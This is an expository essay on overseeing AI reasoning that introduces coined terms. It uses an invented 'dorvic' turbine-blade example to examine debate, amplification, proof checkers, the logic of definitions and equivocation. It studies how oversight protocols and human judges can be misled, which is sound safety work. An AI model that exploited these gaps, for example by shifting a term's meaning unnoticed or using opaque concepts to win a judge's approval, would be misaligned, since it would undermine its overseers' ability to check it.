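# Overseeing AI reasoning that introduces concepts the reviewer has never learned

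## Reviewing reasoning that uses words the reviewer does not know

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and deciding whether to accept, reject or correct it. In the narrower job of overseeing an AI's reasoning, a reviewer decides whether to rely on a derivation, the chain of steps in words or symbols that the system gives to support a conclusion. The reviewer may be a person or a weaker AI system that people already trust. The job gets harder when the derivation introduces a coined term (a new word or symbol, or an old word in a new sense) and later steps depend on it, because a reviewer who never learned the term can read every sentence and still not know what the conclusion claims.

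Developers need such verdicts during training, because they cannot train a system on a task without some signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drives well. But nobody can reliably score a design for a city's transit system by looking at it, and learning from how the system turns out would take a decade. Verdicts matter after training too, because the overseer of a deployed system is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

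A reviewer who could not have produced a derivation may still be able to check it, because checking is often easier than producing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who could never work out the motor commands can still see whether the robot landed it. Training on human feedback depends on this difference, so it becomes difficult when checking is also too hard. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's research plan, noted that AI systems had begun to produce outputs that even experts find difficult to understand, for example on hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define *scalable oversight* as the problem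 of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

### How reviewers get lost

Sometimes a derivation is simply too long. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer could understand any one clause, but even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that all the clauses together do what the client wanted.

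A short derivation can be just as opaque if the reviewer lacks the training to follow it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof step in which the free functor from sets to groups is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. These terms come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Most people have never learned them, but many mathematicians have, and textbooks explain them.

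Suppose an AI system has studied scans of millions of turbine blades and records of which blades later cracked. It writes that blade 638 is *dorvic*, that dorvic blades do not crack within 10,000 hours of flight, and that blade 638 is therefore safe for another 10,000 hours. The argument is three lines long and logically valid. But "dorvic" is the system's own word for a pattern it learned to pick out, and no engineer can see what the dorvic blades have in common. Here the reviewer cannot follow the argument because it uses a concept that no person has learned.

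More time solves the contract problem, at least in principle, and so do more lawyers, since they can divide up the pages. Hiring a mathematician solves the functor problem. Neither remedy works directly on the blade problem, because rereading the three lines for a month adds nothing to reading them once, and there is no specialist in dorvic blades to hire. An engineer could spend that month studying the blades that the system labels dorvic, and might eventually learn to recognise them, though this isn't guaranteed. Reviewing the blade would then take only ordinary expertise, but the engineer would have gained that expertise by learning something new about blades rather than by reviewing the derivation.

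Discussions of oversight often treat the last two cases as one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists two situations in which human supervision fails to scale: the AI acts faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. The second situation covers both the functor and the blade, although human experts exist for only one of them.

The difference also affects how reassuring it is when experiments show that AI help improves human review. Bowman and colleagues gave people questions that specialists can answer but that neither unaided participants nor the AI models of the time answered well. Participants who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. This is encouraging for cases where the reviewer lacks expertise that specialists have. But the experiment needs specialists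 who know the right answers, so it couldn't be run on a concept that has no specialists.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a more everyday task, judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided human raters was right on 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people judged only the sentences on which the AI was unsure, using search results and quoted evidence. People relied too much on the assistant when it also displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict, whereas evidence they could read and weigh for themselves helped. The web has no such evidence about the dorvic blade, so a reviewer would have mostly the system's own explanation, which is close to the kind of help that Jain's raters relied on too much.

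### The aim of amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls its version of the problem *amplified oversight*. Jain and colleagues explain that this name replaces "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest spreading oversight across many outputs, when the harder problem is judging even one. For a single input and the AI's output, Shah and colleagues want human feedback as good as the person could give if they understood all the reasons the system produced the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

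The two conditions fit the examples rather well. Unlimited reflection would resolve the contract example. Understanding all the reasons would resolve the functor and blade examples, but nobody yet has that understanding for the blade. The aim may still be sound, because it sets a standard for the feedback without requiring anyone to reach that understanding. However, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of feedback meets the standard when there is nobody to compare it with.

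Shah and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, noting that an AI may act on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on concepts that can be learned from experience but have no succinct description in natural language. They want oversight to take such reasons into account even when nobody can make them explicit, but there is not yet a method for doing this. A related problem, getting an AI to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

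### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, usually a person, who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method, give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that neither debater expects to overturn. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. The hope is that a debater with a false answer will have to defend a false claim somewhere along that branch, and that its opponent will steer the debate towards that claim. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central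 claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can reject a false total without counting the primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when the true number is 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. She then splits that half in the same way. After about ten splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 961 is prime. The judge divides 961 by 31, gets 31, and Alice loses. The judge only has to add, divide and know what "prime" means.

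If Alice now claims that 412 blades in a fleet of 1,000 are dorvic, the procedure runs as before, and after ten splits the debaters disagree about blade 638. The judge looks at the scan but cannot tell whether the blade is dorvic, because debate has narrowed the question to a single blade without teaching the judge what the word means.

The newest debate protocols, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), still end with a human judging a sub-claim directly. In the 2026 protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob either shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim to pursue. Suppose the original claim holds if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must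 have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so each paper Bob samples at random from those she counts as supporting has at least a one-in-four chance of being misreported. Sampling this way takes much less work than checking every paper. Li and colleagues add that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box that takes in a question and returns an answer.

A real judge may return a bad answer. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched what a safety argument based on debate would need, and one of its key assumptions is "good human input". The team expects random mistakes to average out over training but worries about systematic ones. A word that no judge knows seems likely to cause systematic mistakes, for instance if judges side with whichever debater sounds more familiar with it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*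 (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wrong verdicts can increase a learner's mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, it constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes in total if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels apart from *k* corrupted ones, good methods make roughly *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These results concern worst cases with arbitrary errors, so they do not contradict UK AISI's expectation about random ones.

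Irving and colleagues think a judge can sometimes evaluate an argument without knowing the words in it. If both debaters accept the three premises about functors and dispute only the conclusion, someone who knows no category theory can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they do not understand. They also limit the idea to concepts that people can handle by fixed rules, and say that human reasoning routinely uses concepts nobody knows how to formalise. Logic alone is also not enough in the blade example, because the debaters there disagree about a premise.

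### Amplification

Amplification gives the person helpers instead of opponents. In a thought experiment from *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants as capable as you are. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but they work so fast that you see their answers at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, and so on. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the assistants are copies of an AI system. A person splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the system to give the combined answer on its own, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and then split usefulness into waiting times, capacity and the needs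 of particular groups of riders.

The person needs familiar vocabulary both to think of the subquestions and to know what to do with the answers. If an assistant reports that one transit design is much more dorvic than the other, the person cannot say whether that counts for or against the more dorvic one. Another copy of the assistant can explain the word, but only if an explanation in simpler terms exists. Debate is somewhat less demanding because the debaters find the weak points and the judge comes in at the end.

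Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem asks where an item ends up after a fixed reshuffling of 64 items has been repeated many times. The program repeatedly halves the number of reshuffles until it asks where a single reshuffle sends one item, and that smallest question automatically receives the correct answer. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as when it was trained on the true answers. The method can therefore work when the smallest questions are answerable, which this set-up guaranteed. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

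### What kind of weakness the theory allows for

Both procedures began with the assumption that the reviewer is short of computing power. In the usual theory, the judge is an efficient algorithm that knows what the question means but lacks the time to work out the answer. That is a good model of the contract. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that formal analyses of debate even treat human judgements as defining what is correct, and under that assumption a judge who misunderstands the last question cannot be wrong about it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops a related method with a single AI, likewise assumes that the reviewer has a description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. It lists the case where the reviewer has no such description as a problem for future work.

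Lechner and colleagues think this picture is wrong about where the AI's advantage lies. They doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems. When a system seems to solve them, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about the world that humans have not. If they are right, the typical case is more like the dorvic blade than the contract.

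Debate experiments have mostly not tested whether a judge can assess reasoning that uses concepts it has never learned. In the original experiment, two AI debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge. The judge was 88.9% accurate with these pixels, compared with 59.4% with random ones, but it could already recognize the ten digits and lacked only the rest of the image. Shah and colleagues describe many later studies that hide a passage of text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. In these studies too, the judge lacks information it could understand if shown. There is also little evidence from practice, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

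### Chains of thought and proof checkers

Much of what reviewers read today is *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) likewise defines a reasoning trace as whatever a model produces before it commits to a final answer. The text is usually in ordinary language, but there is a lot of it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts it as only part of the massive amount of material that an overseer of AI agents faces.

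A *proof checker* is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It is as reliable on page 3,000 as on page 1, and it works without any understanding of concepts such as functors. Someone still has to write the definitions and the theorem in the checker's language, and anyone who wants to use the result has to understand what the theorem states.

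### Questions for a reviewer

When a derivation uses a newly coined term, a reviewer has to decide whether familiar words could replace it, whether its definition could introduce an unproved claim, and whether it keeps the same meaning throughout. How often do language models coin terms in their reasoning, and do those terms contribute to it? If an AI models the world using concepts that people don't have, what would an honest report from it look like?

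Other questions concern the reviewer. Can people learn a new concept from a machine, and how would anyone know they had? Can debaters teach a judge the missing concept without gaining a new way to mislead? What does a formally checked proof guarantee to someone who cannot follow its ideas, and does accepting the proof because it passed the check count as oversight? How much can a reviewer find out about an unfamiliar concept by testing the predictions it leads to? On what grounds could anyone accept an argument that an AI system is safe if the argument is written in terms that nobody outside that system has learned?

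## Kinds of definition, and when a new term can be replaced by old ones

A coined term does little harm if the reviewer can replace it with familiar words. Whether they can depends mostly on how the derivation introduced the term. In the blade example, the AI system could have introduced "dorvic" in four ways.

It could have given an *explicit definition*, such as "a blade is dorvic if its walls are at least 2 millimetres thick and it has no pore wider than 0.1 millimetres". An engineer could then measure blade 638 to check whether it is dorvic. Such a definition can give a new word any meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses the example of a "raimex", meaning a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Anyone who knows this definition can be certain that raimexes are rational without observing one.

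The system could instead have given *axioms*, which are sentences the term must satisfy. Suppose it states that every blade cast in a vacuum is dorvic, and that no dorvic blade has a pore wider than 0.1 millimetres. The engineer can work out what follows from these sentences, but they leave open whether a blade cast in air with only tiny pores is dorvic.

It could also have given *examples*, perhaps by labelling 20 blades in a fleet of 1,000. Those labels are consistent with all 2^980 ways of sorting the other 980 blades into dorvic and not dorvic. People can still learn words from each other's examples because they tend to notice the same things. If someone says "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'", the listener knows which insect is meant, even if the branch also carries insects too small to see, because both people see only one. An engineer and an AI system looking at the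 same scan may notice different things.

Finally, the system could have *used the word without defining it*, as it did in the original three-line argument. The engineer can ask for a definition or treat every sentence that contains the word as an axiom. The second option is risky because the system may have used the word in more than one sense.

### Two demands on a definition

Logicians traditionally make two demands on a definition. *Eliminability* requires that the definition let you prove every sentence containing the new term equivalent to some sentence in the old vocabulary. *Conservativeness* requires that every old-vocabulary sentence you can prove using the definition is one you could also prove without it.

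Suppose we call a number G if it is greater than 3 and less than 10. We can then replace "some G number is prime" with "some number greater than 3 and less than 10 is prime". If you make this replacement on every line of a proof, you get a proof that never mentions G, so the definition doesn't let anyone prove anything about numbers that they couldn't prove without it. Mathematicians rely on this when they trust a computer-checked proof that contains thousands of new definitions.

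A definition can imply a contradiction if it leaves a variable unspecified. Suppose we call a number G if it is greater than *y* and less than 10, without saying what *y* is. Then 5 is G if *y* is 0 but not if *y* is 6. The definition therefore implies that 5 both is and isn't G, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Defining a name can introduce a claim in a less obvious way. "Let K be the flaw that makes blades crack" implies that exactly one flaw makes blades crack. The engineer can eliminate K by writing "the flaw that makes blades crack", so the definition meets the first demand, but it fails the second unless someone has already shown that there is exactly one such flaw. The standard rules for defining a name therefore require a proof that exactly one thing fits the description.

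A term can also be conservative without being eliminable. One example is the word "true", added to the language of arithmetic with one axiom for each arithmetical sentence, such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4". These axioms add no new theorems about numbers. You can remove "true" from a claim about one quoted sentence, but not from "every theorem of arithmetic is true". A reviewer may therefore know that a new term is conservative and still be unable to replace it.

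The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a definition meets or fails these demands only relative to a particular old language. For oversight, the relevant language is the reviewer's. A coined term defined in the vocabulary of category theory is eliminable for a category theorist, but not for a turbine engineer.

### When the rules for a word prove too much

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word *tonk*, which joins two sentences as "and" and "or" do. Its two rules let you infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, and infer B from "A tonk B". An engineer who has photographed blade 638 can argue: "I photographed blade 638. So I photographed blade 638 tonk blade 638 will never crack. So blade 638 will never crack." Each step follows a rule, and the same two steps lead from any sentence to any other.

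*Proof Theory and Meaning* (Restall 2007) contrasts two early replies to tonk. J. T. Stevenson argued that no truth table fits tonk, because when A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false. Nuel Belnap, without using truth tables, pointed out that we already have views about which sentences follow from which when we define a new word. New rules may add inferences that involve the new word, but they must not add any between old sentences. Tonk fails this demand, which is again conservativeness, because its rules do add such inferences.

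Belnap's test suits a reviewer well because it concerns only conclusions that the reviewer can already understand. Of the two axioms for "dorvic" above, one gives a condition for calling a blade dorvic, and the other states what follows if a blade is dorvic. Together they imply that no blade cast in a vacuum has a pore wider than 0.1 millimetres. This is a claim about casting, so it needs evidence from casting, even though it was derived from axioms for a new word.

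Belnap also considered a weaker demand, that the rules should determine how the new word behaves. His example is *plonk*, whose only rule is that from B you may infer "A plonk B". The rule is conservative, but both "or" and a connective that always produces a true sentence satisfy it. A derivation that uses plonk cannot lead the reviewer to a false conclusion in old words, but the reviewer still doesn't know what "A plonk B" means.

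Whether rules are conservative depends on the background logic, sometimes with odd results. Restall shows that even the rules for "and" are not conservative in a strict logic where every premise must contribute to the conclusion. Joining *p* and *q* with "and" and then splitting them again lets you infer *q* from the two together, which that logic did not previously allow. Tonk, by contrast, is harmless in a logic where inferences do not chain, so that A can lead to B and B to C without A leading to C. Cook built such a logic in 2005, and Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez (2025), in *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk*, offer a simpler approach. This is little help to a reviewer, because a derivation is a chain of inferences. Button (2015), in *Knot and Tonk*, sensibly argues that we can study languages that contain tonk but must refuse to add it to the languages we use.

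Philosophers still disagree about whether every definition must be conservative. Hume's Principle states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs pair off one to one. Some philosophers treat it as a definition of "the number of", although in a suitable logic it implies that at least *n* objects exist for every *n*. George Boolos found a principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conservative definitions never contradict each other like this. A reviewer who approves non-conservative definitions one at a time could still end up with a contradiction.

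### Terms that a theory introduces together

Scientific theories often introduce several terms at once without defining any of them separately. Suppose the AI system explains cracking with two new words. A quantity called *halm* builds up in a blade each time the engine starts, *dorvic* blades lose halm as they cool, and a blade cracks once its halm passes a certain level. If an engineer asks what either word means, the answer will use the other.

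The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed replacing such words with variables. The theory then becomes "There are a quantity and a kind of blade such that the quantity builds up each time the engine starts, blades of that kind lose it as they cool, and a blade cracks once the quantity passes a certain level." This *Ramsey sentence* contains no new words. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) explains that it implies exactly the same old-vocabulary sentences as the original theory. A reviewer who reads it instead therefore loses none of the theory's predictions.

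Rudolf Carnap added a second sentence to connect the new words to the variables: if any quantity and kind of blade fit the theory, then halm and the dorvic blades do. By itself, this second sentence implies only logical truths in the old vocabulary. Together, the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory, but they separate its claim about blades from its convention about words, and only the claim needs evidence.

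Lewis wanted full definitions. On his account, halm is the first member of the only pair that fits the theory, and the dorvic blades are the second. If nothing fits, the words name nothing, just as "phlogiston" names nothing. He also treats a theory as false if several pairs fit it, and thinks scientists can reasonably hope to avoid this. The theory alone implies only that at least one pair fits. His definitions imply nothing new by themselves, but adding them to the theory lets you prove that exactly one pair fits. Lewis accepts this consequence because he thinks anyone who introduces terms through a theory implicitly claims that just one set of things fits it.

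Lewis's old terms can be any words we already understand, including technical ones, and he concludes that we understand the new terms just as well. He seems right if understanding the terms means understanding what the theory claims. But an engineer who knows that halm is "whatever quantity behaves like this" still has no way to measure it in blade 638.

Ramsey's method also exposes a weakness in the original dorvic argument. Its premises were that blade 638 is dorvic and that dorvic blades do not crack within 10,000 hours. Replacing "dorvic" with a variable turns them into a single claim: "There is some group of blades that includes blade 638 and whose members do not crack within 10,000 hours." If any collection counts as a group, this is true exactly when blade 638 does not crack within 10,000 hours, because the group could contain only that blade. Without further information about "dorvic",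 the premises only restate the conclusion. They become informative once the system ties the word to something else, such as a pattern in the scans.

### The argument that new terms are no barrier

An optimist about oversight might argue that coined terms never stop a reviewer in principle:

1. A derivation is finite, so it introduces finitely many coined terms, one after another.
2. Each coined term has an explicit definition that uses only familiar terms and earlier coined terms.
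3. Replacing a term with its definition never makes a valid step invalid.
4. So the reviewer can replace the last coined term, then the one before it, and continue until only familiar terms remain.
5. A reviewer can check any derivation in familiar terms.
6. Therefore, a reviewer can check any derivation, whatever terms it coins.

Premise 1 is safe to accept. Premise 3 holds in ordinary mathematics, although replacement can fail inside quotation marks or after a phrase such as "the engineer knows that". Step 4 follows from the first three premises, because the terms are ordered so that repeatedly replacing a term with its definition never leads back to the same term.

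Premise 2 is needed here. Suppose a blade is dorvic if most of the blades cast beside it are dorvic. Replacing "dorvic" with its definition brings the word back, and the definition fits equally well if every blade is dorvic or if none is. But some definitions can use their own term without causing this problem. We can define powers by saying that *m*^0 is 1 and that *m*^(*n*+1) is *m*^*n* times *m*. Then 2^3 becomes 2^2 × 2, and after three more replacements it becomes 1 × 2 × 2 × 2, where the process stops.

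### What unfolding costs

Premise 5 has a problem even when every definition is explicit. Suppose a derivation describes a computer that changes state with each tick of its clock. It defines a *1-jump* as two ticks in a row, a *2-jump* as two 1-jumps in a row, and so on up to a *30-jump*. Each definition uses the previous term twice, so each round of unfolding doubles the length. The last term unfolds into 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, occurrences of "tick". A reviewer who read one per second, day and night, would need about 34 years, although the 30 definitions fit on one page.

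Real mathematics also grows this way. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 460,000 entries in MathLib, a large library of definitions and theorems for the proof checker Lean. An entry is typically written in roughly 50 to 120 tokens, however many layers of earlier entries it builds on. Its fully unfolded length roughly doubles with each layer, and there are up to about 300 layers. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unfolds into about 10^104 basic symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures overstate the effort of understanding a theorem, because they include unfolded proofs as well as definitions, and you can know what a theorem claims without reading its proof. But they do show that mathematicians cannot be working by unfolding everything completely.

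Instead, they learn useful facts about each term. Set theory defines the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. In most proofs, the only fact needed is that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. Someone who knows this can forget the definition. Unfolding it would add distracting facts that have nothing to do with pairs, such as that *x* is a member of a member of ⟨*x*, *y*⟩. Similarly, anyone who notices the doubling can read "30-jump" as "1,073,741,824 ticks". But not every nested term has such a summary, and finding one takes some insight into the new terms.

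Debate is another way to avoid reading the billion-word version, using the same halving as in the prime-counting example. If Alice claims that a 30-jump takes the computer from one state to another, she has to name the state halfway through, which gives Bob two claims about 29-jumps to choose from. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single tick, which the judge can check. The judge needs to understand only "tick" and how each jump combines two smaller ones. This works because every claim splits into two smaller claims and Alice can work out the halfway states. Where those conditions hold, the reviewer's problem with a tower of explicit definitions is its length, which makes it more like the long legal contract than the dorvic blade.

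### Terms without an explicit definition

Even if the system gives only axioms for a new term, an explicit definition may exist. *Beth's theorem* applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". If the axioms and the facts in the old vocabulary together always determine exactly what the new term applies to, then the term can be explicitly defined in the old vocabulary. The definition may be long, and the theorem fails for some stronger logics.

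In 1900, Alessandro Padoa described a simple way to show that axioms do not settle what a term applies to. You keep all the old facts the same and find two different ways to apply the new term that both satisfy the axioms. If the only axiom is that dorvic blades do not crack within 10,000 hours, "dorvic" could apply to every blade that lasts that long or to no blade at all. The reviewer cannot derive a definition from this axiom and has to ask for more information.

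Defining a term by examples leaves a similar gap. If the system labeled every blade in a fixed fleet, the engineer could replace "dorvic" with a list of serial numbers in any claim about that fleet. But the engineer could not use the list to classify new blades, which are usually the ones the engineer wants to know about.

The optimist has a good reply if the system recognises dorvic blades with a neural network. The network's calculations are ordinary arithmetic, so the system could define a blade as dorvic if those calculations give a number above 0.5 for the blade's scan. This definition is explicit and conservative. It may require millions of multiplications, but a computer can do them, and the engineer can then confirm that blade 638 is dorvic.

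This reply preserves premise 2, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 5. The engineer now knows every word in the definition but still cannot see why a blade with a score above 0.5 should last 10,000 hours. They could have checked a claim about thick walls and small pores against what they know about metal, but they cannot check a claim about the network's score that way. Someone would have to test it against records of real blades or work out what the network detects. So even a perfect definition can leave the reviewer without the concept they need to judge the claim.

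### Abbreviations and terms that need something more

Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell called the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* mere "typographical conveniences". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, they also wrote that the definitions most deserved the reader's prolonged attention. Both remarks can be right, because a definition that adds no new claims may still pick out an idea that nobody had thought to name.

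For a reviewer, a coined term is only an abbreviation if its definition is explicit and conservative, and if the derivation stays readable and convincing when the definition replaces the term. "Dorvic" passes this test when it means "having thick walls and small pores". The engineer may still doubt that such blades last 10,000 hours, but ordinary engineering can address that doubt because it is about the blades.

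A 30-jump is still an abbreviation in the logician's sense, but the reviewer has to learn a fact about it or use a procedure that unfolds only one branch. The network's version of "dorvic" requires evidence that its score predicts cracking. Halm requires evidence that something fits the theory, and then a way to measure it. If the system offers only examples, the engineer has to learn to recognise new cases. If it offers no definition at all, the engineer should return the word to the system before anyone relies on it.

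Replacing a term with its definition also assumes that the term means the same thing on every line, but a word's meaning can change partway through an argument.

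## How a new term can change its meaning partway through an argument

Suppose an engineer argues: "Blade 638 is sound. Sound blades last 10,000 hours. So blade 638 will last 10,000 hours." The engineer calls the blade sound because its surface has no cracks. The 10,000-hour figure comes from tests on blades that had no cracks on the surface or inside. Both premises may be true, but they don't support the conclusion, because blade 638 could have a crack inside.

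This is *equivocation*, an argument that seems valid only because a word changes meaning between steps. You can test for it by giving each meaning its own word. The premises become "Blade 638 is surface-sound" and "Fully sound blades last 10,000 hours", and it doesn't follow that blade 638 will last 10,000 hours unless someone also shows that every surface-sound blade is fully sound. A word with two meanings is harmless if the argument keeps the meanings separate or proves the link it needs between them.

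*Meaning drift* is a gradual change in how a term is used, without anyone explicitly redefining it. Suppose a derivation defines a dorvic blade as one with no pore wider than 0.10 millimetres. A later step counts a blade with a 0.11-millimetre pore as dorvic because it is so close to the limit, and the next step admits 0.12 for the same reason. After ten such steps of 0.01 millimetres each, the limit has doubled. A reviewer who compares each use only with the previous one may miss the drift, but checking against the original definition would reveal it at the first change. Drift becomes equivocation when the derivation applies a result about the original dorvic blades to the wider group.

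Vagueness differs from a change in meaning, because a vague word can keep one meaning throughout an argument. "Small pore" has borderline cases, but an argument about small pores can still be reliable if it would hold for any cutoff size, provided you use the same cutoff at every step. Vagueness makes a change in meaning easier, though, since no single use of the word is clearly wrong.

Openly redefining a term is also legitimate. If the derivation explicitly redefines "dorvic" to allow pores up to 0.20 millimetres, the reviewer knows that earlier results about dorvic blades need new proofs. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models resist fallacies, likewise describes equivocation as an unannounced change of meaning. Its criteria call for familiar words with several senses, such as "light", so it does not test coined terms.

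### Why coined terms are more exposed

If a derivation calls 9 a prime number, a reviewer who knows the word will object without looking up the definition. The reviewer won't have that reaction to a misuse of a new term such as "dorvic", because they have seen it only in this derivation. If the term's meaning changes partway through, the new use looks like further evidence of what the term means.

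A derivation can also redefine a common word instead of inventing a new one, but then the usual meaning can mislead the reader. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote questions about a fictional trading desk and restaurant group with their own vocabulary, and withheld the definitions from the models answering them. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors but in the same order, at 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%. A reviewer who receives only one passage of a long derivation may also lack the definitions it depends on.

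A word's usual meaning can interfere even when readers can see the new definition. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) told language models to read "doctor" as "forest" and tested whether they still leaned towards "hospital". Interference was greater when a model more strongly preferred the familiar association, except in items built on antonyms. An invented word avoids this interference, but readers then have no sense of its normal usage to help them notice when it is misused.

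### A false proof built from two acceptable lemmas

Suppose a derivation calls a sequence of numbers *calm* if neighbouring terms differ by at most 1. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … is calm, and 0, 2, 4, 6, … is not. Many pages later, without mentioning the change, the derivation treats a sequence as calm if some fixed number, perhaps 2 or 50, is at least as large as every difference between neighbouring terms.

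**Lemma A: the sum of two calm sequences is calm.** If neighbouring terms differ by at most *C* in one sequence and at most *D* in the other, they differ by at most *C* + *D* in the sum, so the lemma holds on the bounded reading. It fails on the original definition, because two differences of 1 can add up to 2.

**Lemma B.** A calm sequence that starts at 0 is at most *n* after *n* steps. Each step adds at most 1, so *n* steps add at most *n*. This proof needs the original definition, because on the bounded reading 0, 5, 10, 15, … is also calm, and it reaches 5*n* after *n* steps.

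The derivation now takes two calm sequences that start at 0. By Lemma A, their sum is calm, and it also starts at 0. By Lemma B, the sum is at most *n* after *n* steps. But if both sequences are 0, 1, 2, 3, …, their sum after *n* steps is 2*n*. After ten steps it is 20, but the derivation allows at most 10.

| Meaning of "calm" | Lemma A | Lemma B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring terms differ by at most 1 | False | True | False |
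| Neighbouring terms differ by a bounded amount | True | False | False |

A charitable reviewer would pass both lemmas. At Lemma A, the reviewer asks what "calm" would have to mean for the proof to work and sees that bounded differences are enough. At Lemma B, the reviewer asks the same question and finds that the proof works if the differences are at most 1. This only shows that each lemma is true on some reading of "calm", while the conclusion needs a single reading on which both are true. The change in meaning is even easier to miss if two people review one lemma each, as they might under amplification. Charity is still usually sensible, because many unclear steps in real proofs are badly written rather than false.

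The two readings are also easy to confuse because they often give the same result. Mathematicians often ignore constant factors, and a sequence whose neighbouring terms differ by at most 50 becomes calm in the original sense if you divide every term by 50. If the derivation had concluded only that the sum is at most some fixed multiple of *n*, it would have been right on both readings. The change matters here because the conclusion gives an exact bound, which should have been 2*n* under the original definition.

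AI reviewers seem prone to the same charity. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models a programming task about counting runs of non-space characters, then replaced "characters" with increasingly obscure terms, ending with "phonemes" and "morphemes". Every model kept writing a program that just split the text at spaces. They conclude that models map unfamiliar jargon onto the nearest likely interpretation. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could spot a term in the wrong context but could not reliably judge its definition, and had trouble noticing when a definition was incomplete.

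AI reviewers also accept many flawed proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts check 888 proofs written by language models, then asked other models to judge them. The best model rejected only 55.8% of the invalid proofs for a sound reason. Kong and colleagues think models struggle with errors that appear only when you consider the argument as a whole. The error in the calm example is of this kind. Their main error categories don't include changes of meaning, so the results don't show how many of the missed errors were equivocations.

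### How small risks accumulate

Suppose that each time a derivation reuses a coined term, there is a 1% chance that the term's meaning shifts without the reviewer noticing. If the reuses are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed shift in 200 reuses is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. That chance passes 50% after 69 reuses. To keep it to 5% over 200 reuses, the chance of a shift at each reuse would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

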